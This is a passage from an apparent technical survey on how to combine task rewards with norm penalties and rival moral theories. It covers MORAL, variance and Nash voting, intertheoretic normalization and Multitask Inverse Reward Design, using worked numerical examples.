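Peschl and colleagues next replaced the informative queries in Delivery with random pairs. The mismatch between the agent's behaviour and the target kept falling as the number of informative queries grew, but with random pairs, 50 queries gave a worse result than 25. They suspect that random pairs from the agent's own recent behaviour are often too similar to provide much information.

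They also gave random answers to some of the queries. The mismatch rose sharply when 10% of the answers were random and more slowly after that. Even with 30% random answers, informative queries did slightly better than randomly chosen queries with perfect answers.

This kind of noise may be relatively harmless because it leaves the judge's underlying priorities unchanged. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) simulated people whose priorities changed or fluctuated. When the changes were drastic and each case had many features, queries chosen to be informative did no better than random ones, and sometimes did worse. The same happened when people's judgments were far from a weighted sum, which is the form MORAL assumes.

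In the last test, a hostile judge preferred whichever trajectory broke more vases, but the agent still broke fewer as training went on. Both learned rewards favoured avoiding vases and MORAL doesn't allow negative weights, so no available combination could reward breakage. Peschl and colleagues point out that this protection requires every component to produce safe behaviour. They left the delivery reward out of this test. With it included, a hostile judge could probably have caused breakage by shifting the weight to deliveries. Like MORAL, Multitask Inverse Reward Design aims to preserve what the experts agree on, but it combines conflicting rewards in a different way.

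### What the expert's return measures

Dividing by a return makes sense only if a return of zero means something, and for a learned reward it usually doesn't. Suppose an episode always lasts 50 steps and the expert's return is 10, ignoring discounting. Adding 0.1 to the reward at every step gives every trajectory 5 more points, so no preference between trajectories changes. The expert's return rises to 15, however, and the normalized differences between trajectories shrink by a third. Other offsets do more damage:

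| Added per step | Expert's return | Normalized differences, relative to no offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| +0.1 | 15 | 0.67 |
| −0.1 | 5 | 2 |
| −0.19 | 0.5 | 20 |
| −0.2 | 0 | Undefined |
| −0.3 | −5 | 2 |

At −0.19 per step, a single answer has far too much influence on the weights, which is the problem that normalization should prevent.

AIRL settles on a particular offset, which reflects how predictable the expert is. Fu and colleagues show that, with ideal training, f(s,a) equals the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. The expert's return is then the sum of these logarithms over the episode, and its size is the expert's *entropy*, a standard measure of unpredictability. A perfectly predictable expert has zero entropy, so MORAL would have to divide by zero.

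The effect can be large even for experts who make some mistakes. Suppose two experts each break a norm on 1% of steps in a 50-step episode. The first has only one acceptable action at each step and takes it the other 99% of the time. The second has two equally good actions and splits the 99% between them. Their entropies over the episode are about 2.8 and 37. Before normalization, a violation scores 4.6 points below an acceptable action for the first expert and 3.9 for the second. After normalization, the gaps are about 1.64 and 0.11. The first expert's norm is then roughly 16 times as strong as the second's, mainly because the first expert had fewer good options. Real training only approximates the ideal, so the effect in the published experiments may have been smaller.

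With enough consistent answers, the learned weights would correct such errors, but the scale still affects what happens before then. The average weights are equal at the start, so the agent values matching one expert's whole return as much as matching another's. Suppose each learned reward counts good deeds, and one expert helps 6 people per episode while the other cleans 12 tiles. Helping one person then starts out worth as much as cleaning two tiles, only because the cleaner got more done. These starting weights shape the agent's early behaviour, and therefore which trajectories the person compares.

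### Can people supply the weights?

All the answers in these experiments were simulated, and trained agents supplied the demonstrations. Peschl and colleagues expect human feedback to be less consistent.

MORAL's main attraction is that people set the exchange rate by judging behaviour. Many people could watch two robots and say which one behaved better, even though few could say how many packages are worth as much as helping a stranger. MORAL's use of close calls also helps, because choices near the break-even point are the most informative about the exchange rate.

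There is some evidence that people's moral trade-offs are stable enough to measure. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) gave people moral dilemmas that allowed compromises. Many participants chose options that partly satisfied both conflicting values. Their judgments also passed a demanding consistency test from economics, which checks whether a person's choices could all come from a single ranking of the options.

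*Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) measured an exchange rate directly by asking 200 people to act as managers and assign projects to either a human worker or an AI system. The participants knew how accurate each would be and how much the human would enjoy the work. On average, 1 point of accuracy offset 3.46 points of enjoyment (95% confidence interval 3.11 to 3.87). Like the courier's penalty, this rate doesn't depend on the noise scale. The choices were hypothetical, but nobody told the participants which trade-off to make.

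Studies of robots and other interactive systems often tell participants which trade-off to aim for. Merker and colleagues listed four objectives for 12 people and showed them three trajectories that followed the correct reward, then had them compare ways for a robot to carry coffee. *CRED* (2026) scored the rewards it inferred from people's answers against weights the researchers had chosen. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), 21 online workers balanced realism against vivid colour in magazine covers to match an assigned editorial goal. Such studies test whether people can communicate a known trade-off, which is easier than deciding what the trade-off should be. Even so, one participant in the coffee study wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature the robot had asked about.

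In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 participants tuned a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft and chose very different weights for crashing, tilting and landing safely. Some of this variation may be harmless, since different weights can lead to the same behaviour.

People also change their minds. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over several days to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. When the same pair came up again, participants changed their answer about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. A random answer to a two-way choice is wrong half the time, so matching this inconsistency in MORAL's noise test would mean making 12–40% of the answers random. MORAL's error had already risen sharply at a lower share of random answers. MORAL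 may face even more inconsistency because it deliberately asks about close calls.

Some of these changes may come from reflection and others from fatigue. Keswani and colleagues argue that we can't distinguish the two from choices alone. MORAL's update rule treats every answer as evidence about one fixed set of weights, so if a person changed their mind after reflection, it would average their new view with the one they had abandoned.

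Developers can also distort the exchange rate after collecting the answers. *REMOR* (2025) used human votes to set the weights of a reward for training a model to write peer reviews. Some of the fitted weights were negative, which the researchers considered implausible, so they required positive weights. They then applied min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest weight from all the others, and made the weights sum to nine. The subtraction changes the ratios between weights. For instance, weights of 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.5 and 1, so the third weight goes from 1.5 times the second to twice the second.

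### Whose answers count

MORAL can learn from many demonstrators, but it relies on a single person to choose between them. If that person cares little about cleaning, the agent will do little of it, even if many experts demonstrated it. Pooling many people's answers would avoid giving one person the final say, but the pooled weights might not match anyone's view.

Some newer methods keep the disagreement visible. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, group people with similar priorities and learn weights and a policy for each group. They tested the method on simulated societies. A robot that serves everyone would still need a rule for choosing among the policies. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits weights for each individual, then uses a democratic filter and a jury.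 Unlike MORAL, it lets people give negative weight to things that others value. This represents real disagreement better, but it removes the restriction that stopped the hostile judge from rewarding broken vases.

Using language models as judges would not avoid the problem. Collins and colleagues gave their management task to 21 models, and 13 had exchange rates significantly different from people's.

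### Rare and severe violations

MORAL's comparisons come from the agent's own recent behaviour, so people rarely get to judge violations that the agent rarely commits. Peschl and colleagues suspect that the preference-only method failed to protect vases because trajectories with few broken vases rarely appeared in its queries. MORAL's demonstrations made up for this gap, but they can't do so for a violation that no expert had the opportunity to commit.

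Designers could write hypothetical cases about severe harm, but people's answers may not yield a usable weight. *Big Data in Insurance* summarizes research on *protected values*, such as human life, which some people refuse to trade for any benefit or would trade only for an extremely large one. Such a refusal fits any sufficiently large penalty, so the prior would largely determine the size of the learned penalty.

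People also struggle to judge the size of large harms. *Beyond ordinal scales* cites a survey in which people were willing to pay about the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Taken literally, the answers would make each bird in the largest group worth about a hundredth as much as each bird in the smallest.

If a designer set a norm penalty by asking people, its size would also depend on how the question was asked. Health researchers sometimes ask how many years of life a person would give up to be free of a condition, and sometimes how many people cured of one condition would be equivalent to a given number cured of another. Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Trading people versus trading time*, note that the two methods give different values for health.

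### Using the weights somewhere new

The ratios in Delivery show why learned weights may not transfer. A target of 3:1:1 means three deliveries per person helped, which is different from valuing a delivery at a third of helping a person. MORAL finds weights that produce the target ratio on the training maps. If people stood farther apart, helping each one would take more steps, and the same weights would probably lead the agent to help fewer of them. Meeting the judge's unchanged target would then require new weights.

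People's exchange rates can also depend on the situation. When Collins and colleagues told another 600 people how important each project was, 1 point of accuracy offset 2.96 points of enjoyment at low stakes, 4.03 at medium stakes and 6.11 at high stakes. At high stakes, an agent that learned its weights from low-stakes projects would give enjoyment about twice as much weight relative to accuracy as people do. The learned rewards may also transfer poorly. Peschl and colleagues found that agents trained from scratch on their AIRL rewards performed worse, which suggests that the rewards were specific to the situations the original imitator had encountered.

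One response is to let the weights vary. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built a robot that stores a user's spoken or written wishes as rules for particular settings, such as keeping farther from people in a crowded room. A vision-language model describes the scene, and a language model converts the relevant rules into weights for a navigation policy. The policy can adjust to new weights without retraining. The user can read and edit the rules, but the language model sets the weights.

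## Trolley problems in a grid: giving each moral theory equal say

MORAL weighted its rewards using a person's answers. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, studied agents whose rewards stand for rival moral theories, each with its own measure of wrongness. They proposed rescaling the theories so that each one's influence depends only on how likely it is to be right. Philosophers had already debated such rules, and much of that debate is also relevant to rescaling a norm penalty.

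### Five people on the track

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can flip a switch that diverts it toward one bystander. Utilitarianism judges acts by the well-being they produce, so it counts everyone who is harmed. Deontology judges them by rules, and the version used here counts only harm the agent actively causes. Ecoffet and Lehman built the problem as a small grid in which the agent must reach the switch before the trolley reaches the fork.

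Each theory has a *choice-worthiness* function W, which scores what the agent does and works like a reward function. The agent also has a *credence* C in each theory, meaning the probability that the theory is right. The obvious way to combine them is to maximize expected choice-worthiness:

$$R = \sum_i C_i W_i$$

With five people on the track, the scores are:

| | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
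| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| Deontology, multiplied by 10 | −10 | 0 |

Switching gains 4 points under utilitarianism and loses 1 under deontology, so an agent with credence c in utilitarianism switches when 4c > 1 − c, or c > 0.2. Under the second version of deontology, switching loses 10 points, and the condition becomes 4c > 10(1 − c), or c > 0.71. The two versions rank all options and all gambles between them identically. Yet an agent that finds both theories equally likely will switch with the first version and not with the second. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that neither version is more correct, because there is no known way to convert a count of people harmed into a degree of responsibility for harm.

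### Voting from equal budgets

They instead propose *proportional say*, the principle that a theory's influence should be proportional to its credence, regardless of the scale of its scores. They tried two ways of implementing this.

In *Nash voting*, each theory has its own neural network, which votes for or against every action at each step. All the networks start an episode with the same budget, and a vote costs its absolute size. The agent multiplies each vote by the theory's credence and takes the action with the highest total:

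$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_i C_i V_i(s,a)$$

In an example from Lehman and Ecoffet's slides for *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, a theory with 20% credence votes +1 for doing nothing and −2 for switching, which uses 3 of its remaining 3.5 points. A theory with 80% credence votes −0.5 for doing nothing and +1 for switching, which uses 1.5 of its 2.1 points. Weighted by credence, the votes total −0.2 for doing nothing and 0.4 for switching, so the agent switches.

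The networks train against one another, each learning to maximize its own theory's return. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten doesn't increase its budget, so it doesn't give the theory more influence.

Multiplying the votes by credence is safer than multiplying the budgets. Suppose a vote of size v uses v² of a theory's budget, and budgets are proportional to credence. Deontology, at 40% credence, has a vote of at most √0.4 ≈ 0.63 and loses to utilitarianism, which at 60% has √0.6 ≈ 0.77. If someone then divides deontology into two variants that agree about the trolley, with 20% credence each, their votes add up to 2√0.2 ≈ 0.89 and deontology wins.

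In the trolley grid, Nash voting followed the theory with the higher credence, regardless of how many people were on the track. With only one decision to make, a network gains nothing by saving any of its budget, so it uses all of it even when the options differ little under its theory. When an episode contained two trolley problems in a row, and the networks had no information during the first about how many people would be on the track in the second, they held back votes if the first problem had low stakes. The first decision then depended partly on the stakes.

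### Making votes match values

*Variance voting* takes away the networks' freedom to exaggerate. It computes each theory's votes from Q_i(s,a), the return that theory i expects after action a:

$$V_i(s,a) = \frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_a \big(Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)\big)^2\right]$$

Here μ_i(s) is the average of Q_i over the k available actions, and σ_i² is the variance across actions, averaged over the states the agent meets. If a theory's scores grow tenfold, so does σ_i, and the votes stay the same. So variance voting made the same trolley decisions whether switching scored −1 or −10 under deontology.

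Ecoffet and Lehman derive this formula from Nash voting. Suppose each network must output votes of the form (Q − β)/α, and each vote uses up budget in proportion to its square. Changing β shifts a theory's votes for all actions equally and can't affect the winner, so the best β is the one that uses the least budget, which is the mean of Q. The best α is then the smallest the budget allows, which is σ. Equal budgets therefore produce variance voting when votes have to reflect a theory's actual values. The derivation assumes that votes don't affect which states come next, which is rarely true of an agent's decisions.

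Q_i also has to assume that the compromise policy, rather than theory i alone, will choose later actions. In one grid, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but it must first lie to his guard. Utilitarianism is indifferent to the lie, and deontology disapproves of it. Standard Q-learning assumes that each theory will control later steps, which made the utilitarian vote for lying too strong. The agent often lied and then didn't push the man, which is no better than doing nothing under utilitarianism and worse under deontology. Learning Q_i from the actions the agent took removed the error, apart from rare cases that Ecoffet and Lehman attribute to unstable training.

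### One decision or many

The trolley grid also shows why σ_i should average over many states. During training, X varied uniformly from 1 to 10. The calculation below simplifies the experiment by treating each episode as a single choice between switching and doing nothing.

Switching improves the utilitarian score by X − 1, and the root mean square of this difference over all the episodes is √27 ≈ 5.2. The deontological difference is always 1. After normalization, the agent switches when

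$$c\,\frac{X-1}{5.2} > 1 - c$$

If the agent instead normalized within each decision, both differences would always become the same size, so it would follow the theory with the higher credence.

| People on the track | Credence needed, normalizing within the decision | Credence needed, X from 1 to 10 | Credence needed, X from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
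| 10 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.86 |

Normalizing within one decision removes the difference between high and low stakes, as can happen in language-model training when GDPO standardizes each reward within a group of answers. Normalizing over many decisions keeps that difference, but the exchange rate then depends on which decisions the designer includes. At equal credence, flipping the switch counts as much as harm to 5.2 people if training has at most ten people on the track, and as much as harm to 57 people if it has up to a hundred. A designer who widened the range to make the agent more robust would also make it much more reluctant to switch.

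In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) call the two approaches *narrow* and *broad* normalization. They prefer broad normalization mainly because some decisions matter more to one theory than to another. For example, whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian but a great deal to a Kantian.

Narrow normalization can also produce cyclic choices. Suppose three equally credible theories rank three options as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Given two options at a time, narrow normalization follows the majority, so it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

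Broad normalization needs a list of possible decisions and a probability for each. MacAskill and colleagues would use the decision-maker's *fundamental prior*, the probabilities assigned before any evidence, so that the comparison between theories never changes. This is hard to apply, but they accept the difficulty because their aim is to say which choice is correct, not to give a usable procedure.

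Ecoffet and Lehman instead use the states that the agent meets under its current policy. This is practical, but the policy and the variances affect each other. They describe an environment where the process never settles. Whichever theory wins the vote on the first choice, the agent then faces a second choice with higher stakes under that theory than under the other. This raises the winning theory's variance and weakens its votes, so the other theory wins the first vote next time. The variances did settle in their trolley experiments.

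### Compromises and irrelevant options

Another grid adds a middle option. The agent can push the large man, switch the trolley toward two people, or do nothing. With five people on the main track, the scores are:

| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Switching is second best under both theories and avoids the worst outcome under each. Apart from small artifacts, Nash voting never chose it, because the network with the higher credence could always get its top-ranked option chosen. When networks were trained without information about which theory they would face, they sometimes chose switching. Variance voting chose switching whenever the two credences were fairly close, and more often as X rose.

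Variance voting did worse when Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent in the original trolley problem a "doomsday" action, which scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Both theories rank it last and the agent never takes it, yet adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had switched before. The new action raises the variance of utilitarianism much more than that of deontology, so utilitarianism's votes on the other actions shrink. In the simplified calculation, the deontological penalty for flipping the switch weighs as much as harm to about 31 people, up from 5.2, and the credence in utilitarianism needed for the agent to save five people rises from 0.57 to 0.89.

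Variance normalization could do the same to a norm penalty. If the delivery robot's simulator gained an action that injures a pedestrian, with a norm score of −300, the penalty's variance would rise and its weight would fall. The robot would then lose fewer task points for trespassing, even though it never injures anyone.

Deleting any option that all theories rate badly would solve the doomsday case, but a third theory that rates doomsday highly would bring the option back, even with a tiny credence. Kenneth Arrow's theorem implies that, unless one theory always decides the result, any deterministic voting system must sometimes let an irrelevant option change the winner or choose an option that every theory ranks below another. Variance voting avoids the second fault. Nash voting ignored the doomsday action, but Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, without proof, that it has the second fault.

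They trained each variant only once. Nash voting was often unstable, and in those cases they chose the plot that seemed to them closest to equilibrium. The reasons for each failure are clear from the formulas, but the exact boundaries between decisions are less certain.

### Why variance and not range

In 2000, Ted Lockhart proposed a simpler rule, known as *range normalization*, which treats the best available act in every situation as equally right under all theories, and the worst as equally wrong. MacAskill and colleagues object that the rule favours theories that sort acts into just two groups, even in a version that covers all decisions.

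Their example is Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. The lie covers the absolutist theory's whole range, from permissible to forbidden, while saving her family covers only a minute fraction of the utilitarian range. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory falls to 0.000001%.

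Variance normalization reduces this effect. A theory that puts many acts at each extreme has a large variance for its range, so normalization shrinks its scores. When most acts lie close together and only a few are extreme, the variance is small for the range, so differences among the ordinary acts keep more weight.

The argument that variance gives equal say is geometric. Picture each theory as a point with one coordinate per option, equal to the option's score. An indifferent theory gives all options the same score. As Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, explains, equal variances put all theories at the same distance from indifference. With n equally weighted options, that distance is

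$$\min_b \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - b)^2} = \sqrt{n}\,\sigma$$

This depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If we add up the absolute differences instead, the same argument supports equalizing the average distance from the median. If we count only the largest difference, it supports equalizing the range. These three measures of size gave different ghost penalties in Pac-Man. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer variance because only variance follows from reasonable assumptions under both of their formal definitions of equal say.

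They also consider the objection that theories have no claim to fairness, since unfair treatment can't harm a theory as it can a person. If a theory implies that little is at stake, we should presumably represent it that way. The three disagree about whether equal say reveals anything about how theories really compare, but they still think it is useful for preventing fanaticism, where a theory with almost no credence determines nearly every decision because it assigns enormous stakes. Without equal say, a theory that forbids lying for any benefit smaller than saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives would do this even at a credence of 0.0001%.

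### Theories that share a unit

Some theories may not need normalization at all. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, gives the example of Clara, who is sure that pleasure is good but unsure whether beauty is good in itself. One of her theories values only pleasure, and the other values both. If they agree completely about why and how much pleasure matters, a unit of pleasure can be the common unit. Let p be her credence in the pleasure-only theory, and measure beauty by the amount of pleasure that the second theory counts as equally good. The expected value of an option is then

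$$\text{pleasure} + (1-p)\cdot\text{beauty}$$

At p = 0.6, an option with 7 units of pleasure and 10 of beauty is worth 11, which beats an option with 10 units of pleasure and no beauty. Variance normalization would give a different exchange rate. If beauty varies independently of pleasure, the second theory has the larger variance, so normalization would make pleasure count for less in that theory merely because it also values beauty. Giving theories equal say therefore distorts their common unit when they have one.

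Tarsney concedes that the approach may not apply widely. It requires the theories to value the shared good for the same reasons, and he doubts that anyone could show why an agent split between utilitarianism and absolutist deontology should kill one person to save seven but not six.

Anchoring Pac-Man's learned weights on a shared event relied on a similar assumption, and the choice of event changed the ghost penalty. Tarsney reports that an earlier proposal failed for a related reason. It matched theories on sets of options where their value ratios agreed, but different sets could imply different exchange rates.

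### A plan that every theory ranks worse

Gustafsson argues that methods without a real comparison between theories can lead an agent into plans that are worse according to all of them. Suppose an agent has 50% credence in each of two theories. It will soon read an argument that raises its credence in one of them to 60%, and it will then choose between "up" and "down":

| | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
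| Argument favours theory 1: score under theory 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Argument favours theory 1: score under theory 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Argument favours theory 2: score under theory 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Argument favours theory 2: score under theory 2 | 5 | 4 |

Normalizing by either range or variance over the two available options makes the gap between their scores the same size under each theory, so the agent follows the theory with 60% credence and goes up in both cases. If theory 1 is right, the argument favours it with probability 0.6, so always going up has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going down scores 4. The figures for theory 2 are identical, so it can be calculated in advance that always going up has the lower expected score whichever theory is right.

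One reply is to normalize once over the whole set of possible choices. The two theories then get equal scales by symmetry, and the agent goes down because 3.4 is less than 4. Gustafsson answers that a choice shouldn't depend on options that are no longer available. He also objects to the fundamental prior of MacAskill and colleagues because he finds it implausible that the right choice now depends on probabilities someone held in the past. He adds that duplicating an option could change the variance and therefore the decision.

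These objections are weaker for a trained agent than for a person. An agent's reward function usually stays fixed after training, and it would be odd to recompute the penalty for a violation whenever the list of available actions changed. Sensitivity to duplicates is still a practical concern, since a simulator may contain several nearly identical actions.

Gustafsson concludes that maximizing expected choice-worthiness may be the best approach even if its exchange rates are arbitrary, because keeping them constant rules out such plans. Variance voting doesn't guarantee constant rates. Ecoffet and Lehman's method lets a designer update an agent's credences without retraining it, but it also estimates new variances for the new credences, so an update can change the exchange rate.

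### Credences that depend on the action

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, deliberately allow an agent to choose an action that every theory ranks worse. Their firefighting robot can save scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right one. Two versions of utilitarianism favour the left room. The first scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and the second scores them 4 and 3. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in the first version and 0.4 in the second.

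The robot has too little computing power to predict consequences well, but the second theory judges the right room by a simple rule about saving lives, which needs no prediction. Szabo and Modgil therefore change the credences for that room alone, to about 0.13 and 0.87. The left room scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and the right room about 2.61, so the robot saves the patient.

They defend the result as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Their example is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a higher rate in four of the six largest departments. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to enter.

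But moral scores, unlike admission rates, usually have no natural zero. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores preserves all its preferences, yet the left room now scores 1 and the right room 0, so the robot saves the insulin. The subtraction lowers the two totals by different amounts, 1.2 and 2.61, because the credences differ between the rooms. Szabo and Modgil leave open how theories get their scores, but their method needs a justified zero as well as a justified unit. For a norm penalty, full compliance is a reasonable candidate for zero.

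### Where a task reward differs from a moral theory

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that their methods may also be useful outside ethics, because an experimenter may find it easier to balance the influence of several rewards than to tune their weights. A designer could apply variance voting to a task reward and a norm penalty, and the formulas would work, but much of the justification for them would not apply.

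A credence is the probability that a theory is right. Delivery points record what the robot's operator wants, and nobody has 50% credence in them as a moral theory. Giving the points and the norm equal say means treating the operator's gains as being as important as other people's claims, and evidence about which moral theory is right can't justify that choice.

Credences also add up to 1, so splitting a theory into two versions splits its influence between them. Trade-off weights don't have a fixed total, so if a designer splits a norm about pedestrians into two nearly identical penalties, normalizes each and adds both with a weight of 1, the norm's influence roughly doubles.

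Equal variance would also make the penalty for a violation, in task points, depend on how common violations are among the robot's options. Suppose the options' task rewards have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the norm model scores a trespass at −1 and everything else at 0. If a quarter of the options involve trespassing, the penalty's standard deviation is 0.43, and at equal weights one trespass offsets about 12 task points. If only 1% do, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and one trespass offsets about 50 points. These offsets would be the same if the model scored a trespass at −1,000. If the designer normalized each norm separately, the robot could end up stricter about a rare breach of etiquette than about a common way of hurting people.

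Following a suggestion by MacAskill, Ecoffet and Lehman add up any theories that share a unit before normalizing the total. A designer could do the same with norms whose relative severity is known, for instance from raters' choices between lotteries. This would preserve the ratios of severity between violations, and the designer would only have to choose how much weight the norms as a whole get against the task.

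## Multitask Inverse Reward Design: combining behaviour instead of numbers

Variance voting and the other methods so far make two sets of numbers comparable and then add them. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) instead proposes Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), which works out how an agent would behave under each reward, mixes the two behaviours, and looks for a single reward that explains the mixture. Behaviour has no units, so this might seem to avoid the need for an exchange rate.

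The method is for conflicting evidence about one person's wishes. Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she nearly always eats cake. An algorithm that learns from her words will be confident that she wants toast, while one that learns from her choices will be confident that she wants cake. Multiplying the likelihoods of the two sources, as Bayes' rule prescribes, works badly here because one of the two likelihoods is close to zero for every candidate reward. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) do multiply the likelihoods of demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. They point out that joint inference avoids the problem of scale that arises when a separate reward is learned from each source and the rewards are then combined. But joint inference relies on a correct model of each source, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume that at least one model is wrong. They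 therefore want a spread of plausible rewards, which the agent can narrow down later by asking Alice.

### From two rewards to one mixture

MIRD produces each combined reward in three steps:

1. Draw a mixing proportion b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Each comes from an agent following the first reward with probability b, and otherwise from an agent following the second.
3. Run inverse reinforcement learning on the whole set, as if one person had produced it.

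Repeating the steps gives a distribution over combined rewards. Policy orchestration in Pac-Man also switched between two policies, but its switch was trained on a weighted sum of rewards, whereas MIRD mixes the policies at random.

The rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of cakes, and the learning step finds a reward whose policy matches the average feature counts in the data. If F₁ and F₂ are the average counts under the two inputs, the combined reward leads to

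$$F = bF_1 + (1-b)F_2$$

The true return is also a weighted sum of these counts, so it lies between the returns from acting on each of the two inputs. Acting on any reward in the distribution is therefore no worse than acting on the worse input, which is also the worst outcome of picking an input at random.

Adding rewards gives no such guarantee. In one example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, each input reward sends the agent to a different state, and both states have a feature that neither input rewards. The sum sends the agent to a third state without that feature. If that feature is what matters, the sum does worse than either input. But the guarantee is weak for norms. If one input is a task reward that sends the delivery robot through every garden, the guarantee allows the combined reward to do the same.

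### Whether scale drops out

MIRD depends on the scale of the rewards because Krasheninnikov and colleagues simulate the trajectories with a soft planner. This planner chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula, so scaling up a reward makes the simulated agent choose the best actions more consistently. A perfect planner would remove this dependence.

For the delivery robot, the garden route earns 5 more task points than the pavement, so at β = 1 an agent following the task reward trespasses 99.3% of the time. Only the scale of the norm penalty varies in the table.

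| Penalty per trespass | Trespass rate, norm penalty alone | Trespass rate, half-and-half mixture | Garden's lead if the rewards are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 73% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 27% | 63% | 4 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 50% | −5 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 50% | −95 |

Scale still has a limited effect. A very small penalty produces a nearly random agent, which dilutes the norm's half of the mixture. Once the penalty is large enough for consistent compliance, increasing it further changes nothing. A higher β reduces the effect of scale because it brings the planner closer to perfect.

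The guarantee also assumes that the final agent plans softly with the same β. An ordinary optimizer would turn a 63% trespass rate into 100%, and a rate just under 50% into zero. Krasheninnikov and colleagues computed action values with an ordinary planner in their experiments, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover those experiments.

An earlier method avoids having to put separately written rewards on one scale. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let designers write a separate reward for each training environment, then inferred a common reward under which the resulting trajectories score well. The inference uses only the best trajectory for each written reward, so multiplying one of those rewards by ten wouldn't affect it. In their main user studies, people finished 51.4% faster than when they wrote one reward for all the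 environments, and the resulting rewards led to 69.8% less regret in new environments.

### What a good combination should preserve

Krasheninnikov and colleagues set four criteria for the distribution of combined rewards:

- It should include every hybrid that takes each feature's weight from one input or the other, in case each input is wrong about different features.
- It should include trade-offs between those of the two inputs.
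- It should keep behaviour on which the inputs agree. The strong version applies to each feature separately, the medium version applies when the inputs lead to the same behaviour overall, and the weak version applies only when all the hybrids do too.
- It should lead to each input's behaviour about equally often.

The paper compares MIRD with five methods that work directly on the reward weights, and with a variant, MIRD-IF, that simulates behaviour from all the hybrids.

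| Method | Hybrids | Intermediate trade-offs | Agreement | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the inputs | No | No | Medium | No |
| Treat each input as the truth plus Gaussian noise | Yes | Yes | None | No |
| Random averages of the inputs | No | No | Medium | Roughly |
| Random averages of the hybrids | Yes | Yes | Weak | Roughly |
| One hybrid at random | Yes | No | Weak | Yes |
| MIRD | No | No | Strong | Yes |
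| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |

MIRD's failure on intermediate trade-offs can produce odd results. In another example from the paper, Alice can take a 9-hour flight for $1, a 5-hour flight for $2, a 2-hour flight for $6 or a 1-hour flight for $9. One input gives an hour nine times the weight of a dollar, and the other does the reverse. Averaging the two sets of weights selects the $2 flight, which is a sensible compromise.

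Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't run MIRD on this example, but the result follows from their formulas. A half-and-half mixture of the cheapest and the fastest flight averages $5 and 5 hours, which add up to 10. The two middle flights add up to only 7 and 8, so a reward that reproduces those averages has to make the agent avoid them. At β = 1, the learning step would therefore award about 2.3 points for every dollar spent and every hour flown. If the airline added a 20-hour flight for $20, an agent with this reward would book it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do warn that a reward for use in a new environment has to be close to the true one, not just reproduce the right behaviour in the old environment.

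### Cake, toast and pasta

The methods were tested in a small simulated kitchen, where an agent can turn flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or toast. None of these steps is reversible. The agent uses a version of attainable utility preservation, which discourages actions that would reduce the return still achievable under the plausible rewards.

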